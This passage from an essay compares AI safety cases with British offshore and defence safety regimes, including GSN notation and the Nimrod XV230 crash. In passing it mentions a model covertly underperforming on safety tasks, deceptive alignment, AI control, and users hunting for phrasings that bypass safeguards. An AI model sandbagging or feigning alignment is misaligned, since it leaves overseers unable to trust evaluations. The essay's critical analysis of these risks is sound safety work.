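The illustrative limit is strict by British standards. HSE's withdrawn guidance extends the Canvey Island criterion to accidents of other sizes by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The highest tolerable frequency for 1,000 deaths at one site is then 1 in 100,000 per year. The guidance puts the start of the broadly acceptable region about a hundred times lower, almost exactly at Buhl and colleagues' limit.

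No developer could show by observation that its model met this limit, because that would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Offshore disasters are also rare, but analysts could estimate their risk from leaks and ignitions that had happened many times. Frontier AI has no comparable record of the steps that lead to mass death, and engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

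Developers have an enormous amount of data on ordinary use. A million test conversations without a harmful answer would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million produce one. If the model then holds 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, a condition Littlewood and Strigini emphasised. Unlike a gas leak, somebody who wants help with a weapon will search for the one phrasing that works and can pass it on to others.

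The model may also behave differently depending on how a task looks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Testers who can't rule out such underperformance can't treat their results as a sample of the model's later behaviour.

The people at risk are different as well. An offshore explosion would mostly kill people who work on the platform, and the operator knows how many there are. A frontier model could harm people anywhere, including many who never used it. HSE's limits on individual risk work badly for such a hazard, because a system with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would satisfy the limit for members of the public. Any sensible limit for AI would have to account for the total number of deaths, and somebody with public authority would have to set that limit.

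### Borrowed vocabulary and the argument from inability

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute centre their criticism on who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with vaguer ones and accepting looser risk thresholds. They argue that the companies justify this by appealing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks, and have taken over decisions that belong to democratic institutions. Their main concern is military AI, where risk thresholds are already established.

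The criticism applies more to company safety frameworks than to Buhl and colleagues' paper, whose illustrative limit is fairly strict. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without specifying how many deaths a year the company would tolerate from a model just below them. The companies also chose these thresholds themselves, whereas the Canvey Island figure at least went through Parliament.

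Advocates of AI safety cases can reply that a good argument doesn't always need a probability. If a model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, it makes little difference how often people ask it to. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and they expected early safety cases to rely on it. In their sketch, experts identify the capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and the developer tests whether the model has them. The developer leaves a margin to allow for a year of better prompting and tools, plus some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer writes a new case.

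This form of argument is sound and was convincing for weak models, but it has become much less useful at the frontier. Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In computer security, the argument was already weak in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues noted that existing systems could help conduct cyberattacks.

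Inability arguments also go out of date quickly. The evaluator METR has found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is growing fast, so a claim that holds for one model may fail for its successor. A developer may still show that a model lacks a particular skill, or that a small model lacks all the dangerous ones. For a leading general-purpose model in late 2026, the developer would have to argue mainly that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. With either argument, the developer again faces the problem of estimating how often something fails when a person, or possibly the model, is trying to make it fail.

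A developer could still apply part of ALARP without solving that problem. Under HSE's guidance for chemical sites, the operator makes the demonstration essentially by answering two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A developer could list the further tests and safeguards it could use, including a later release, and justify each one it had rejected. But it would count the revenue and the lead over competitors lost by waiting as costs, and without an estimate of the risk nobody could calculate whether those costs were grossly disproportionate.

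## Writing the argument down: defence standards, Goal Structuring Notation and the Nimrod crash

When nobody can calculate a system's risk, a reviewer has to judge the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim of safety. AI researchers get their idea of what that reasoning should look like partly from British military procurement. Buhl and colleagues use the definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts with suppliers.

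### From required methods to required arguments

Work on the standard began in early 1989, according to *Safety Management* (1991), an article in a naval engineering journal. The drafters started from a large defence contractor's procedures and tested their first draft on live projects. The ministry published an interim version in April 1991 and a second issue in 1996. Under the interim version, according to Froome (1994), engineers sorted possible accidents into categories, then gave each function and component a safety integrity level, a grade based on how its operation could affect safety.

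The third issue, dated December 2004, no longer required suppliers to follow specific processes, as Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Instead, they had to justify their systems in a safety case, with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products, since a buyer cannot prescribe how to develop something that already exists.

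AI papers quote the fourth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which mainly clarified the text. It defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument supported by evidence, but adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The contractor must maintain the case throughout the contract, and the case must cover the system's whole life, from concept to disposal. The contractor also keeps a hazard log, a running record of possible accidents, their causes and the action taken on each. It must provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one test does not undermine the whole argument. If data from the system in service might contradict the safety case, the contractor must find out whether it does and, if so, fix the problem.

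In this standard the "Duty Holder" is a ministry official responsible for the system's safety, not the company. The contractor writes the case on the official's behalf, and the two must agree that the risks are low enough. If they cannot agree, they negotiate, with an arbitrator acceptable to both. The ministry decides whether to appoint an independent safety auditor, who may be an employee of the contractor. The definition that AI papers borrow therefore comes from an arrangement between a supplier and a customer who wants the equipment, whereas HSE had no comparable interest in getting a platform into service. The standard counts lost defence capability among the costs of reducing a risk.

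The eighth and current issue of the Ministry of Defence's standard (2023) changed every "should" to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Contractors that use novel technology must consider failure modes that nobody has seen. The ministry also accepts that, with machine learning, engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement to the software that fulfils it. The contractor must then find another way to argue that the system meets the requirement.

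### How the notation works

Readers easily get lost in a long safety argument written as prose. In the 1990s researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which sets out the argument as a diagram. Tim Kelly described it in his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*. GSN became common in defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it.

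In GSN, a goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the author breaks a goal down into smaller ones. A solution is an item of evidence, such as a test report. The author can also attach context that fixes the meaning and limits of a claim, assumptions that the author takes as true, and justifications that give the reason for a choice.

Suppose an oil company wants to show that the temporary refuge on its platform is good enough. A small part of the diagram might contain the following boxes:

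- **Goal 1:** The refuge protects everyone on board for one hour during a major fire.
  - *Context:* Up to 155 people are on board, and "major fire" means any fire listed in the platform's risk assessment.
  - *Justification:* One hour is HSE's benchmark.
  - *Strategy:* Consider each way in which the refuge could fail.
    - **Goal 2:** The walls keep out the heat for an hour.
      - *Solution:* Report of a furnace test on a wall panel.
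    - **Goal 3:** The air inside stays breathable for an hour.
      - *Assumption:* The ventilation dampers close when the alarm sounds.
      - *Solution:* Report of a smoke leakage test.
    - **Goal 4:** The steel underneath holds the refuge up for an hour.

Goal 4 has nothing beneath it. The author can mark it with a small diamond to show that the argument is still to come, but a reviewer would notice the empty space even without the mark. The gap would be easier to miss in a long report, where the author could describe the steelwork for ten pages without mentioning how long it would stand in a fire. The loss of Piper Alpha's accommodation block showed why such an omission matters.

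GSN shows the structure of an argument but cannot check its content. The furnace report may describe a new panel, while the panels on the platform have twenty years of corrosion and holes drilled for cables. The list of ways the refuge could fail may be incomplete, and nothing in the diagram shows a reviewer that a branch is missing. An arrow looks the same whether or not the inference is sound. Greenwell and colleagues studied real safety cases in 2006 and found fallacies in the arguments. In the refuge example, concluding that the whole wall will hold because one panel passed its test would be a fallacy.

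Kelly himself warned about some of these dangers in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* summarises. An author can easily draw a box claiming that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated", cite the hazard log as evidence and hide a much messier situation. Complex, colourful diagrams can also make authors and reviewers overconfident.

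There is little evidence on whether writing safety cases, with or without diagrams, makes systems safer. Sujan and colleagues mention studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are valuable to regulators, but one of the two works they cite is Leveson's paper, so this partly repeats the same criticism. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a 2020 review by Habli and colleagues, examines the existing research and how the field could get better answers. Much of the argument about safety cases has therefore focused on individual failures, above all the loss of a Nimrod aircraft.

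### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

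Fuel had touched an exposed hot-air pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. The Military Aviation Authority's manual points out that it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed. An inspector looking for broken parts might have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the layout, which designers had created through modifications decades earlier, and the safety case was meant to find such dangers.

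BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case between April 2001 and March 2005 for more than £400,000, according to passages from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the job as documenting something they already knew.

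The manual lists errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case said that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started, but the area had neither. It said that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, though crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning. It relied on the pipe's insulation without noting that the insulation had gaps and was missing in places. It estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, although such leaks were happening at a rate of 30 a year in 1988.

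Anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected the mistake about the pipe. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The critical fire hazard, H73, was both, according to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off nevertheless took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

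A better diagram would have solved only part of the problem. GSN makes unfinished work easier to see, but BAE Systems had already labelled the fire hazard as open, and the sign-off went ahead anyway. The false statement about fire suppression would have looked like a finished branch of the argument, and somebody had to look at the aircraft to discover the error.

### "Paper safety" and the ministry's response

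Haddon-Cave concluded that the military safety case regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants turned out documents about aircraft types they might never have seen, padding them partly to justify their invoices. Auditors focused more on whether the process had been followed than on whether the argument was any good. He also disliked oversized GSN charts, some of them yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

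He pointed out that similar complaints had been made before, outside the military. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector had called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness had complained that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Even so, Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to write them itself, keep them short and give a major role to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted it to rename them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York had similarly told the review that no system is absolutely safe, so whoever writes a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled".

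In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). Wired-Gov reported that it created the Military Aviation Authority, due to start work by April 2010, with an independent body to audit air safety. The ministry also set up a system of duty holders, named individuals who are now responsible for the risk to life from each aircraft type.

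The ministry considered the new name, "risk cases", but rejected it, as Feakins and colleagues note, and the Military Aviation Authority still calls the documents safety cases. Some of the old problems remained after the reforms. The authority found that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with nothing linking it to the claim of safety. Its audits found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust case, especially when the ministry was buying new equipment.

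Wilkinson objects that Leveson's criticism of safety cases gave too much weight to Nimrod, which he describes as a failure of "what was called a safety case regime". He is right that this regime differed from the offshore one, because the ministry both operated and regulated the aircraft, so BAE Systems never had to convince an outside body like HSE. But that difference makes Nimrod more relevant to AI, because a developer that approves its own safety cases has even less outside scrutiny.

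### AI safety cases and the engineers' criticism

Much of the published work on AI safety cases consists of templates, sketches and examples. Feakins and colleagues list, among others, Anthropic's sketches of safety case components for more dangerous models, an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, and a sketch of a safety case for AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer.

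A 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to assist serious cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim down by type of attack, matches each type with test tasks, and uses the model's results as evidence. Feakins and colleagues object to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" because it rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

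The notation problem is minor, since GSN allows a goal to rest directly on a solution, and Feakins and colleagues' own diagram does this at its lowest level. The template uses a related notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which a missing argument is easier to notice. The wording of the claim is a bigger problem, because no set of test results can show that a model poses no risk. McDermid and Kelly's advice would have led to a more modest claim that the evidence might support.

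Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly justify the release of a model after the developer has trained it, whereas established safety cases are through-life, covering the system from early design to decommissioning. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the evidence. Kelly used the term "apologetic safety case" for a case written after the design was final, which uses whatever evidence is available to excuse a product that is too expensive to redesign. A company that has just paid to train a frontier model will be tempted to write this kind of case.

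Kelly proposed developing the case in three stages instead. A preliminary version explains how the project will meet its safety requirements, an interim version follows the initial design, and an operational version comes just before use. For a frontier model, the preliminary version might explain which dangerous material the developer will remove from the training data, and the interim version might report what happened during training.

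Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss through-life steps, and that researchers at the AI Security Institute have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. They criticise that proposal for splitting up an assessment that should cover the whole system. But offshore operators also submitted separate design cases, so a document for each stage fits the precedent if each one builds on the last.

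These differences matter because advocates justify AI safety cases partly by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that the precedent no longer supports AI safety cases if they leave out the techniques those industries relied on. Their argument is sound, but it does not weaken Buhl and colleagues' other main argument, that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI.

Feakins and colleagues present their own GSN diagram. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events. The first is a model having capabilities that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment,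 and every branch ends in evidence. A reviewer could see immediately if a developer had nothing to put in the development branch.

The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, including papers on filtering training data and on defending models against users trying to bypass their safeguards. Such papers can show a method is promising, but a real safety case would need results for the particular model. Feakins and colleagues say their two events are only examples of many. A developer would have to argue that its own list was complete enough, and the notation cannot reveal a hazard nobody thought of. The deployment branch is especially weak for deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might pass the same tests as an honest one.

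### Should developers argue that their models are safe?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that developers should write safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argued that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" because people who have to argue for a conclusion become worse at judging the evidence. He thinks developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. Leveson had made much the same objection about confirmation bias.

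Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They argue that Greenblatt is repeating safety engineers' own warnings about paper safety, and that his criticism applies to how AI researchers have used the method. This describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't fully answer him. The team that prepared the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to look for hazards, and did it badly because everyone expected the aircraft to be safe. An AI developer with a release date has a similar expectation about its system and a stronger commercial reason to confirm it.

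Greenblatt's risk reports resemble the Risk Cases that Haddon-Cave proposed, since in both the author describes the danger instead of defending the product. Anthropic published a similar report as a pilot in October 2025, rating the risk that its models might sabotage its work as very low but not negligible. This format gives a developer more room to admit what it doesn't know, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would still need the developer to argue, as in a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
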